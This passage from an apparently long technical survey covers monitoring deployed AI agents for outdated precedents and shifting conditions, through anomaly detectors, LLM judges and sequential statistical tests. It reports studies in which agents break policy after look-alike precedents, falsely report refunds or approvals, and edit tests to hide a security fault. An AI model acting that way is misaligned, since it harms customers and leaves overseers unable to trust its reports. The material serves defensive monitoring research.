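The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a setting that also flagged every safe case, so it has little practical value. At the setting with no false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation.

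The second test used a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini. Without a monitor, it did something unsafe in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4% of tasks. With ProbGuard set to stop the agent whenever the predicted chance of safety was below 90%, unsafe behaviour fell to 2.6%, largely because the agent did so little, completing only 10.4% of its tasks. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt at the same threshold, instead of stopping the agent, worked better overall, with 14.1% unsafe behaviour and 47.7% of tasks completed.

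The paper also proves how many past runs are enough to bound the error in the estimated risk. To keep the error within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the least demanding version of the guarantee needs between 185 and 1,016 runs. The experiments used 30 runs for each model, so the guarantee does not apply to them. Even with more runs, it would cover only errors from limited data, not errors from a poor choice of predicates or a change in the environment after training.

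### What counts as normal for an agent

Google now offers behavioural monitoring as a commercial service. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a system that reads the logs and traces of agents running on the company's platform. Fast statistical models flag unusual sessions, and a slower analysis then examines those sessions and gives a verdict with reasons. A further layer checks individual tool calls and their parameters. The system covers tool misuse, abuse of identities and privileges, failures that spread or loop, agents that abandon their assigned role, and runaway use of computing resources.

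Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, reports that the system was in private preview in September. In one example of what it looks for, a user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. This pattern is unusual, even though the agent may produce no error and break no explicit policy.

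Google's overview gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Google runs the analysis separately from the agent to avoid slowing the agent down, so the agent in case B could pay the held account before the analysis finished. In case C, a refund under the old policy looks like thousands of earlier refunds, so the statistical models would probably not pass it on for closer analysis. Google is working on detectors that customers can define themselves, and a shop could use one to specify the new refund window if it knew that the window mattered.

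The service works alongside Agent Threat Detection, which, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*, looks for malicious activity such as connections to known bad addresses. Both are security products, so an honest agent following an outdated precedent isn't an obvious target for either.

Companies also struggle to define normal behaviour for their agents. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports on a 2026 survey by the security company Abnormal AI. Nearly half of respondents rated their organisations "not at all effective" at establishing and maintaining a baseline for agents, while about two in five rated them very or extremely effective. About half had baselines for AI agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins. Respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty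 of defining normal activity as obstacles.

Normal behavior for an agent depends on its task. An agent that opens a payroll file may be stealing data or preparing the payroll, and the log entry looks the same in both cases. Investigators therefore need a record of what the agent was asked to do and whose permissions it used.

An agent's actions also vary when its situation has not changed. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions and found an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences per question, depending on the model. A detector that flagged every unfamiliar sequence would raise many false alarms.

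In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured the consistency of agents' tool sequences separately from that of the arguments they gave to the tools. Six models each ran 19 tasks ten times. To score the similarity of two tool sequences, Yagubyan divided the number of edits needed to turn one into the other by the length of the longer one, then subtracted the result from 1. If one refund run has three calls and another has the same three plus a check for a hold, the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The average was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments, which Yagubyan compared by the share they had in common.

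Tool sequences are therefore a steadier signal than arguments, and in this study they were also more useful. Tasks on which a model's tool sequences were most consistent had a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 61.2% for the others. Differences in arguments did not predict mistakes because many were harmless, such as searching for "alice" instead of "Alice" when the search ignores capitalization.

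For the refund agent, though, the deciding fact is often in a tool call's arguments. A payment of $1,800 uses the same tools in the same order as a payment of $180. A detector that ignores arguments will miss the difference, and one that flags every new argument will also flag many harmless variations. Checking selected arguments against explicit limits avoids both problems.

### When the agent notices nothing

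In case C, the agent looks up the order, finds the headphones precedent, approves the claim and pays. It has completed hundreds of valid refunds this way. The plan suits the task, the steps come in their usual order, and each transition between them is common. A detector of unusual behaviour would therefore correctly find nothing, even though the situation has changed.

Experience-following, which Xiong and colleagues also found in the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, makes this more likely. An outdated precedent that closely matches the request will tend to produce an ordinary run.

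An outdated record can cause obvious trouble. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents records of successful household tasks with commands in an older format. One model completed 72.4% of 134 tasks without the records and only 20.1% with them. Changing 19 of 877 lines to correct the old commands raised the figure to 82.1%.

A monitor has a good chance of detecting when an environment rejects an agent's commands, because the agent gets errors, repeats itself or runs out of steps. But the refund agent's payment tool accepts both valid refunds and refunds that break the new policy, so the agent's run would change only if another part of the system refused the payment.

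An agent's actions may not reveal a change even when the agent has seen evidence of it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions inside the environments of three agent benchmarks. In one, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the help text stated that a command would return the full solution. The model gpt-oss-120b saw this text in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%.

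Some agents may have ignored the solution because using it looked like cheating, so the experiment probably overstates how often they would ignore an ordinary notice. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, raising the same model's reasoning effort from low to high increased its use of the solution from 11% to 37% of runs.

This is a reason for a detector to examine what the agent observed as well as what it did. If a tool's reply includes a new 10-day refund window and the refund agent then pays for a 12-day-old order, the sequence of calls looks normal, but a check that compares the reply with the payment could catch the mistake. That check can't work if the agent never opened the policy, because the run then has no record of the new window.

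Running the agent several times and looking for disagreement does not solve the problem either. In Mehta's study, answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87% to 88% for three of the four models, but they then answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. The fourth model barely improved. Many of the remaining errors were consistent across runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61% of all errors came on questions where the agent followed at most two different sequences in ten runs. A refund agent that retrieves the same outdated precedent each time could easily approve the same wrong refund in all three runs.

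The agent's closing message is weak evidence too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer it had processed a $686 refund when the database held no record of one. On a benchmark that checks the final state of the database, such false reports made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly announce when they have finished. Comparing the message with the database would expose a missing refund, but not the mistake in case C, where the agent made a payment it should not have made.

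People who see the results may notice what automated checks miss. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied silent failures in a personal-assistant system with 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks. People looking at the system's output caught about 70% of these failures, while the automated checks passed throughout most of the incidents. In a review of 15 incidents, the further checks had prevented none, but after Wu updated them, they blocked 87% from happening again.

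## Can a language model judge whether a precedent still applies?

A language model can do some of the work of reading an agent's output and interpreting its records, which people would otherwise do. The system gives the model the precedent, the new context and the rules in force, then asks it which differences matter and whether to continue, ask a person or stop. For the refund agent, a good judge would continue in case D, ask a supervisor in case A and stop in case B. In case C, it would detect that a 12-day-old order no longer fits a 10-day window.

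The judge needs a way to tell which differences matter. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), which tests models on legal reasoning, treats a difference as significant if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot play it down. Suppose the headphones customer sent a courier's damage report and the new customer sends a photo. That difference is easy to play down because both are evidence of the damage. A fraud hold in the new case is significant because nothing in the headphones case raised the same concern.

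### Familiar objects in misleading places

The approach has roots in robotics. Tesla cars have reacted to traffic lights that a truck was carrying and to pictures of stop signs on billboards. They recognised the objects but not their meaning in that setting. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) recreated such scenes in a driving simulator. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a list of short descriptions, and a language model, text-davinci-003, checked the list for anything that might make the car react wrongly.

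The language model caught 92% of the 50 anomalies and wrongly flagged 22% of ordinary observations, or about one false alarm every two seconds. Mahalanobis distance had a similar false-positive rate (21%) but caught only 48%. A detector based on the vision system's own uncertainty caught 30%, with 7% false positives. When the task was instead to notice that the vision system had misidentified an object, the uncertainty detector caught 80% of errors and the language model caught 9%. The language model and the uncertainty detector therefore work better together than either does alone.

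Reasoning about a scene also took too long for a moving robot. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that runs a fast check first. The check embeds the current observation and compares it with observations from normal operation. If none is similar enough, a language model decides whether the robot should carry on or switch to a fallback, such as landing somewhere else.

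Embedding an observation took 0.028 seconds, while GPT-4 took 18.88 seconds to reason step by step. But this reasoning raised the accuracy of its decisions about unusual scenes from 79% to 90%. To allow for the delay, the robot follows a path from which it can still reach its fallbacks. In 500 simulated drone flights, this planner always reached the fallback that the model chose, while a planner that ignored the delay reached it 23% of the time.

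The same design has a serious gap when the fast check compares requests with precedents. In cases B and C, the check finds a perfect match and never calls the slower model. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) describes a cache with a similar limit, where a language model decides whether a stored answer fits a new question, but only if their similarity falls in a middle range. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with people on 99 of 100 pairs from that range, but this isn't evidence about closer matches. A refund agent could instead call the slower model before every payment above a certain size, or whenever a recorded parameter differs from the precedent's.

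### Newer judges

Researchers later tried to make the judgement faster or more reliable. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) have a model do the slow reasoning in advance by listing dangers the robot might meet, such as injury to a worker. The robot then only has to measure how close each new description is to those dangers in embedding space.

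Balanced accuracy was between 0.90 and 0.97 with the best embedding model for each of three datasets, and between 0.83 and 0.87 when the reasoning model o3-mini was asked on the spot. But a different embedding model was best on each dataset, and the one that scored 0.97 on descriptions of boating scenes scored 0.73 on data from a real walking robot. A shop could use the same idea without embeddings by having a model list the facts that could make each type of precedent stop applying, and having ordinary code check for them.

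Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) tested 33 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on real driving photographs in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* The models described the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather separately before deciding whether the scene was abnormal. This raised the share of anomalies caught by about 18.5 percentage points compared with asking directly. A small model fine-tuned on labels from this process, many of them corrected by people, caught 90.8% of anomalies with a single question and was 93.8% accurate.

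*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) tests a model that judges the car's action, because an unusual scene doesn't always call for an unusual action. The model watches an early part of a clip, predicts what the car should do, and compares this with what the car did. On 235 computer-generated clips, it missed 25 of 110 anomalies, while a model that judged the whole video in one step missed 51. It also raised more false alarms, 15 compared with 9 on the 125 normal clips.

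In a variant of this test, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a stop sign on a billboard, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard. Following an outdated precedent is more like failing to react, because the agent carries on when something should have stopped it.

The same variant took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip, a delay that could be acceptable for processing a refund but not for driving a car. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) reduced the time per check to about half a second, partly by storing the model's weights at lower precision. With one method of lowering precision, the share of anomalies caught fell to 10.6%, so a team that compresses the model it uses as a judge needs to test it again.

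### How one correct decision can mislead an agent

The refund agent could decide for itself whether a precedent applies, without a separate judge. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail even when every earlier decision in the session was correct. The researchers studied small agents that run on a user's device and decide whether to carry out requests from a larger model in the cloud.

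Each agent works through a queue of ten requests. In one of the three tasks, it approves refunds, but those above its limit need a manager's approval. The other tasks are deleting files, some of which are under a legal hold, and removing software packages, some of which are still in use. Tian and colleagues made two versions of each queue that differ only in the third request. For refunds, they might look like this:

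| Position in the queue | With a precedent | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $2,150 refund, approved by a manager | Ordinary small refund |
| 7 | $2,400 refund, no approval | The same |

In both versions, the agent should pay the third request but not the seventh. The large refund in third place is a "look-alike", because it resembles the restricted one but someone has lifted its restriction. The effect of the precedent is

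Δ = P(violation | look-alike) − P(violation | ordinary item)

and an agent that judged every request on its own facts would have a Δ of 0.

The share of safe episodes, those without a violation, fell in all 13 open-weight models, which came from nine developers. These are six of them:

| Model | Safe episodes, control | Safe episodes after one correct precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5 | 94.5% | 47.1% |
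| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.0% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 76.6% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 92.2% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 98.9% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 100% | 99.7% |

For Nemotron-3.5, violations rose from 84 to 813 in 1,536 episodes, so Δ is about 0.47. The table shows each model at the sampling setting that produced its largest effect. At the setting all the models shared, Qwen3.8-27B and Seed-OSS-36B had no violations in either version. Total size does not explain the difference. Nemotron-3.5 has 30 billion parameters, slightly more than Qwen3.8-27B, although it uses only 3 billion at a time.

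Repeating a restricted request makes at least one violation more likely. When Tian and colleagues sent Nemotron-3.5 the same request in ten fresh sessions, that chance was about 18% without the look-alike and 75% with it.

They also used an existing benchmark of phone-company customer service and let the models reason before acting. They added a rule against lifting a line's suspension after the contract had ended. Nemotron-3.5 broke this rule in 18 of 384 runs after making an unrelated permitted change, but in 237 of 384 after correctly lifting a similar suspension. The three other models in this test also broke the rule more often after lifting a similar suspension, but the increases were smaller.

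### The agent copies its earlier action

To find the cause, Tian and colleagues edited the agents' histories and ran the restricted request again. When they changed the earlier action on the look-alike from releasing it to skipping it, the agents became more likely to skip the restricted item too. The same edit to an ordinary item changed the skip rate only about a fifth as much. One look-alike was enough to cause the effect, and three more added little.

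An earlier decision tended to have more influence when it more closely resembled the new request. Without a precedent, Qwen3.5-4B never approved the restricted $2,400 refund in 96 runs. It approved the refund in 14% of runs after a permitted refund of $210 and in 56% after one of $2,150. This resembles experience-following, except that the agent copies a decision from the same session instead of a retrieved record.

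When Tian and colleagues wrote each item's status beside it wherever it appeared, at least 87% of the effect disappeared in every model tested. Repeating the rule helped less in the models where they compared the two methods. The agents therefore mainly had trouble applying the rule to individual items.

The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on two of the Qwen models. The probe perfectly separated the restricted item from an ordinary one, with or without the precedent. An agent can therefore encode a difference that should make it stop and still follow the precedent. But the probe also scored the look-alike as restricted, so it was detecting the restriction marking. It doesn't show that the agents encoded whether someone had lifted the restriction.

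Tian and colleagues asked models for a one-word verdict before each action. In the cases where the precedent misled them, most models wrote that the restricted item was allowed. In one refund run, Nemotron-3.5 judged the payment a violation, made it anyway, and then reported that a manager had approved both large refunds. So an agent's statement that it has checked a precedent is weak evidence that the precedent applies.

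### Comparing the remedies

Tian and colleagues tested several remedies, including these three:

| Remedy | Share of the effect removed, by model | Cost during use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging each release in a clean context | 0 to 1.02 | An extra model call per release | More questions to the user |
| Looking up each item's status with a tool | 0.54 to 1.19 | An extra step per item and a reliable source | Two models completed too few ordinary items |
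| Training on paired cases | 0.99 to 1.00 | None | Weak on new kinds of task for some models |

A share above 1 means that the treated agent had fewer violations with the precedent than without it.

In the clean-context check, the same model judges the item again without the session's history, and the release goes ahead only if the model judges the item permitted. The check removed the whole effect in Qwen3.5-4B and none of it in granite-4.2-8B, so a team has to test it on its own model.

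The status tool was less consistent than writing the status beside each item, perhaps because the agent still had to use the tool's answer correctly. Tian and colleagues also point out that a system with access to the true status could block the forbidden action directly. A clean-context judge is more useful when the status depends on interpreting text, such as a manager's email that may or may not approve a refund.

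Paired training takes the most preparation. Qwen3.8-27B, which the precedent barely affected, was the teacher. It worked through 384 queues that each contained a restricted item and a permitted look-alike, and 384 more in which the item's restriction had been lifted. The other models learned to reproduce its decisions through a small set of added weights. Training took less than an hour for some models and about a day for the slowest. After training, nearly every test episode was safe.

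The pairs were essential. Without the permitted look-alike in its training data, granite-4.2-8B was safe in only 42.1% of episodes after a precedent, compared with 81.8% before any training. The choice of teacher also mattered, since students trained on Nemotron-3.5's decisions were safe in fewer than 40% of episodes. On two kinds of task absent from the training data, paired training still worked for most models, but it removed only 9% of the effect in Nemotron-Cascade-2. An organization using this method would need pairs from its own work.

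### Evidence on larger models

All 13 models were small enough to run on one graphics processor. No one appears to have repeated the paired queues on the largest commercial models, but related experiments suggest that those models have similar weaknesses.

*Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on refunds and similar claims. Each model saw a written policy, a request and three past cases nearly identical to the request. On policies invented for the study, changing only the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval rates by 31 to 54 percentage points. These requests were close calls for DeepSeek, so the effect is probably smaller on clear-cut ones. Letting DeepSeek reason first reduced the effect on its decisions from 55 points to 38.

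The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With the decisions hidden, DeepSeek approved requests 26 points less often when it saw them alongside cases that deserved approval than alongside cases that deserved denial, perhaps because the requests looked weaker by comparison. The effect was about as strong on requests that human reviewers would approve as on those they would deny. Hiding the old decision therefore doesn't make a judge neutral. It may be safer to have the judge apply the current rules to the new request before it sees any precedent.

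A mistaken decision in the precedent store can spread through this effect. Yao and colleagues had a model decide each retrieved case again from its facts, then replaced the stored decision with the new one. Without this step, when a quarter of the stored decisions were wrong, new decisions shifted by 18 points if the errors were random and by 40 if they were in the cases most likely to be retrieved. Deciding the cases again reduced both shifts to less than 10 points. By the study's planned measure, which also counted the checking model's own mistakes, the improvement for random errors was 31% to 50%, short of the 70% goal.

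In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested larger models using notes the agents had written in earlier sessions. While an agent did a minor chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, a user told it to stop asking for confirmation. The agent later faced a high-stakes task in which it should have checked first. Fewer than 1% of runs were unsafe without notes, compared with 66% to 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 35% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.7 with notes, depending on the type of task.

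The notes were part of the problem, since 93% of the 599 notes recorded a broader permission than the user had given. Full transcripts of the original sessions usually did less harm, but they still led to unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of runs. A precedent should therefore record the circumstances of a decision, not just a general rule drawn from it.

Another of their experiments is closer to the correct precedents in the paired queues. Agents correctly updated outdated software tests in ten sessions, then faced correct tests that failed because the software was broken. In one case, the software gave unknown users administrator rights. Agents with notes changed the test to hide this fault in 33 of 60 runs, while agents without memory did so in none of 15 runs.

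More capable models were not always safer. On a benchmark of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by breaking the specification, notes raised the cheating rate of Claude Opus 4.8 from 29% to 74%. The rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, rose only from 18% to 19%.

Telling a model to be consistent with its history can make it more likely to act unsafely when that history is harmful. *History Anchors* (2026) gave 17 frontier models a history of harmful actions and let them choose what to do next. Adding one sentence that asked for consistency raised the rate of unsafe choices from 0% to at least 90% in every safety-trained flagship model, while smaller models from the same families were largely unaffected. A designer might easily include such a sentence in the instructions for an agent that is supposed to follow precedent.

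### Facts the judge never sees

A judge can weigh only the facts it receives, so it would miss the hold in case B if the system left out the account record. Elhafsi and colleagues measured the effect of poor information by replacing the object detector's descriptions with accurate ones. The same language model then caught all 50 anomalies, and its false-positive rate fell from 22% to 8%. A judge that can look up records itself is less limited, but it would still miss the hold if it didn't check for one.

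### What a confidence score means

A judge can also give a probability with its answer. These probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers given a probability of 90% turn out to be correct. Models often disagree widely about such numbers. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), three models put the chance that one driving scene was abnormal at 5%, 6% and 10%, while a fourth put it at 90%. With a threshold of 50%, the car would raise an alarm only if it used the fourth model.

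To find out what a score means, the shop needs past cases that people have labelled. If the judge gave 100 of them a score near 90% and only 60 lacked a valid precedent, the shop should treat that score as a 60% chance that a case lacks one.

The answer also depends on how common such cases are. In the test by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-4 caught 89% of dangerous scenes and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones. At those rates, about 90% of flags would be correct if half of all cases were dangerous, but only about 4% would be correct if five in 1,000 were.

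Calibration can also fail when conditions change. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a robot model's internal activity to detect failures and sets upper limits on its own rates of missed failures and false alarms. On unfamiliar tasks, these limits held in at most 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for competing methods. The monitor isn't a language-model judge, but a shop should still recheck its judge's scores after a change of policy, products or model.

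## When should accumulated evidence of a shift raise an alarm?

Suppose the refund agent takes 10,000 actions a day and 10 of them have no valid precedent. A detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so it raises 9 correct flags and about 100 mistaken ones, which means only 8% of its flags are correct. Catching all 10 cases would raise that share to 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. When such cases are this rare, the false-positive rate largely determines whether the flags are worth reading.

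A detector can also wait for several pieces of evidence before it raises an alarm. Waiting suits a lasting change like case C, but in case B the alarm would come too late, so the agent needs one rule for single actions and another for the whole stream.

### Flags on single actions

A raw score, such as an embedding distance or a prediction error, has no natural threshold. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe a way to give it one. They compare a new case's score with the scores of n ordinary cases that the detector did not train on, and calculate a conformal p-value:

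p = (ordinary cases that score at least as high + 1) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 ordinary requests score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A shop that flags every request with a p-value of 0.01 or less will wrongly flag at most 1% of ordinary requests, whichever detector it uses, though a poor detector will catch fewer real problems. This limit assumes that ordinary requests still come from the process that produced the 999. It also applies only to the average over possible reference sets, so with an unlucky set the shop may wrongly flag more than 1%.

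The shop may care more about the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are mistaken. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this rate for a batch of m cases. For a target rate q, it finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most kq/m, then flags the k cases with the smallest p-values.

With 10,000 actions and a target of 10%, the procedure flags ten actions only if the tenth smallest p-value is at most 0.0001. With 999 reference cases, the shop cannot get a p-value below 0.001, so the procedure would flag nothing unless at least 100 actions tied at that minimum. To flag as few as ten, the shop would need at least 9,999 reference cases. It would also have to wait for the day's batch to finish, which is too late to stop a payment. Some versions of the procedure can test actions as they arrive, but Hennhöfer and colleagues note that these are more conservative.

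### Three ways to compare now with then

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic measures whether recent scores have the same distribution as reference scores. If F(x) is the share of scores at or below x, the statistic is

D = largest value of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)| over all x

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, D, is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the reference scores and the recent scores. If 70% of the reference scores but only 45% of the last 100 scores are below 0.2, D is at least 0.25. D uses one number per case, whereas maximum mean discrepancy, which can also compare two versions of a language model, compares whole embeddings.

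Both usually look at a window of recent cases and forget everything before it. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) keeps small pieces of evidence for longer:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here z is a standardised score that averages 0 in ordinary times, and k is an allowance subtracted at every step. With k at 0.5, the sum tends to fall back to 0 when scores are ordinary. If the average score rises to 0.7, the sum grows by about 0.2 a step and reaches a threshold of 5 after roughly 25 steps, even though no single score looks unusual.

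### Why repeated tests fail

A 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable for a test the shop runs once, but if the shop runs it on fresh data every day, the chance of at least one false alarm passes 50% after 14 days and 95% after 60. The chance grows more slowly when the test windows overlap, because consecutive tests share most of their data, but it keeps growing for as long as the shop keeps testing.

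*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms, using streams of scores from a language-model judge. Each time a new observation arrived, a test compared the judge's recent scores with human ones at the usual 5% level. On streams without a change, the test raised a false alarm 75% of the time in one dataset and 67% in the other. On the first dataset's streams that did contain a change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change. A betting test on the same streams raised false alarms about 3% of the time.

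### Betting that something has changed

In a betting test, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each p-value before seeing it. If nothing has changed, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the bet must be fair, meaning that it leaves the gambler's wealth unchanged on average. A common bet multiplies the wealth by εp^(ε−1), where p is the p-value. With ε at 0.5, this is 0.5/√p, so the gambler gains when p is below 0.25 and loses when it is above.

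Here is a short run in which a shift begins at the fourth request:

| Request | p-value | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.625 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.556 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5 | 4.34 |
| 6 | 0.0625 | 2 | 8.68 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 5 | 43.4 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 108.5 |

A shop that accepts a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm should stop when the wealth reaches 100, which happens here at the eighth request. The rule comes from an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939:

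P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

Suppose the gambler quits on reaching 100. The game is fair, so the average final wealth cannot exceed 1. If more than 1% of gamblers reached 100, their winnings alone would push the average above 1. This 1% limit therefore holds however long the monitor runs and however often someone looks at it.

Statisticians call a fair game of this kind a martingale, or a conformal martingale when the bets are on conformal p-values. A conformal martingale reacts much more to a run of odd cases than to a single one. Starting from a wealth of 1, a p-value of 0.001 raises the total to only about 16, and a single case would need a p-value of 0.000025 or less to trigger the alarm. Case B would therefore not trigger it.

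The guarantee fails if the bets are not fair. If weekend requests differ from weekday ones, a reference set drawn only from weekdays gives the gambler an edge every weekend. A fixed reference set can also be slightly off by chance, and the gambler can profit from that error indefinitely. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) uses a correction from earlier work that charges the gambler a fee on every bet to cover the likely size of the error.

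### A comparison on safety classifiers

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested several of these methods on four classifiers that score prompts as safe or unsafe. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different, mostly harmful collection. The main monitor used the KS statistic to compare the last 100 or 200 scores with a frozen reference. Its alarm threshold came from 50 streams without a shift.

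In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor raised its first alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100, the mean delay was 39.7 steps. All 800 shifted streams eventually set off an alarm, so the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms, either before the shift or on the matching stream. Depending on the classifier, the monitor raised a false alarm on 2% to 9.5% of the streams without a shift.

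The shift from harmless to mostly harmful prompts is large, so subtler shifts would probably take longer to detect. The test also measured only whether the scores had changed, and a classifier's scores can change without it becoming less accurate.

When Leong made the harmless traffic more varied by mixing general prompts with code, creative writing and long conversations, the monitor's false-alarm rate on one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. A shop that calibrates its monitor on quiet weeks should expect a similar rise in false alarms during a holiday sale.

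Leong also tried a martingale that starts a new gambler at every step and keeps the latest 50. With one setting for all four classifiers, its false-alarm rate was between 0% and 1%. However, the test streams reused the reference scores, and Leong does not claim a proven limit on the false-alarm rate for long streams. The martingale was also less sensitive than the KS monitor in some tests. When shifted prompts gradually rose to 20% of the traffic for the classifier Llama Guard, the martingale detected the change in 13% of streams and the KS monitor in 97%.

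In an earlier version of the paper, another betting test, which uses the whole history, appeared to detect weak shifts better than the KS monitor. Leong later found that the betting test had used 500 reference scores and the KS monitor only 100. When both used the same 500, the KS monitor detected abrupt shifts faster on average, in 27.5 steps against 35.7, and Leong withdrew the claim. These results support using betting tests to control false alarms, but not to detect shifts faster.

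CUSUM did best in a simulation of weak, lasting shifts. It took about 930 steps to detect a stream in which 4% of the scores had shifted, while the KS monitor reliably detected only shifts of 20% or more. But on mixed traffic, CUSUM's false-alarm rate rose to 100% in one run and barely changed in the other, so a shop would have to test CUSUM on its own traffic before relying on it.

### Shifts that come late

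In the hand-worked run, the gambler lost almost two-thirds of the initial wealth before the shift began, which delayed the alarm by one request. After months of ordinary traffic, the losses can be very large, and the gambler has to win them all back before the alarm can sound. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, proved that the delay of a standard conformal martingale can grow in proportion to the length of the period before the shift.

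The remedy is to divide the initial wealth among many gamblers who start betting at different times. The gambler who starts when the shift begins has lost nothing on earlier bets. The initial shares add up to 1, so Ville's inequality still applies to the gamblers' total wealth.

Liu and colleagues choose the shares so that they shrink as slowly as possible. A gambler who starts after 4,000 observations gets about 1/400,000 of the initial wealth, but if each shifted observation doubles the stake, the gambler makes up the difference in about 19 observations. In their simulations of a moderate shift, the earlier method they build on had a median delay of 24 observations when the shift came at once and 216 when it came after 4,000 observations. The new method's delay grew by only 2 to 4 observations each time the period before the shift became 2.7 times longer. On a stream of photographs that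 became corrupted after 8,000 clean ones, the new method took 51 observations to detect the change, while the earlier method took 245.

They also proved that some slowdown is unavoidable for any monitor that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. A shop that can tolerate occasional false alarms can instead control the average run length, which is the average number of observations before one occurs. One such rule divides the current wealth by its lowest past value. In the run above, this ratio reaches 43.4/0.347, or 125, at the seventh request.

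However, a threshold of 100 then guarantees only that false alarms come after at least 100 observations on average. At 10,000 actions a day, the shop would need a threshold of 300,000 to expect no more than about one false alarm a month. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas warn that an average can hide early false alarms, because a few very long runs can offset many short ones. Their method also limits the chance of a false alarm within the first m observations to m divided by the threshold.

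### Adapting the reference instead of raising an alarm

A standard martingale also reacts to changes that don't affect the agent's decisions, such as more customers from a country it already serves well. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use weighted conformal martingales to avoid many of these alarms. Their system, WATCH, runs one martingale on the inputs alone and another on the model's errors. When the input martingale detects a change, WATCH gives more weight to the reference cases that resemble the new traffic:

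p = sum of the weights of the reference cases that score higher than the new case

The weights add up to 1, and the full formula breaks ties at random. WATCH raises an alarm if the error martingale keeps growing after re-weighting. If this happens without a change in the inputs, the right answers have probably changed, as in case C. If the input martingale also grows, the new inputs are probably too unfamiliar for re-weighting to help.

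With a 1% limit on false alarms, WATCH needed an average of 116 to 190 observations to detect harmful changes in three datasets, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracked the error rate directly. Unweighted martingales were about as fast as WATCH, so the weights help by preventing unnecessary alarms. WATCH needs the right answer soon after each decision, which for a refund agent means regular audits.

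Prinster and colleagues have since corrected their theory, which originally lacked an assumption needed for the p-values to be independent. They report that their experimental results still hold. *What Changed?* (2026) describes an outside test of a re-implemented WATCH, which detected sharp shifts on one benchmark within 34 to 51 samples. The paper's own monitor took 500 to 1,650 samples longer but had no false alarms or missed shifts on the same runs.

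### Combining detectors

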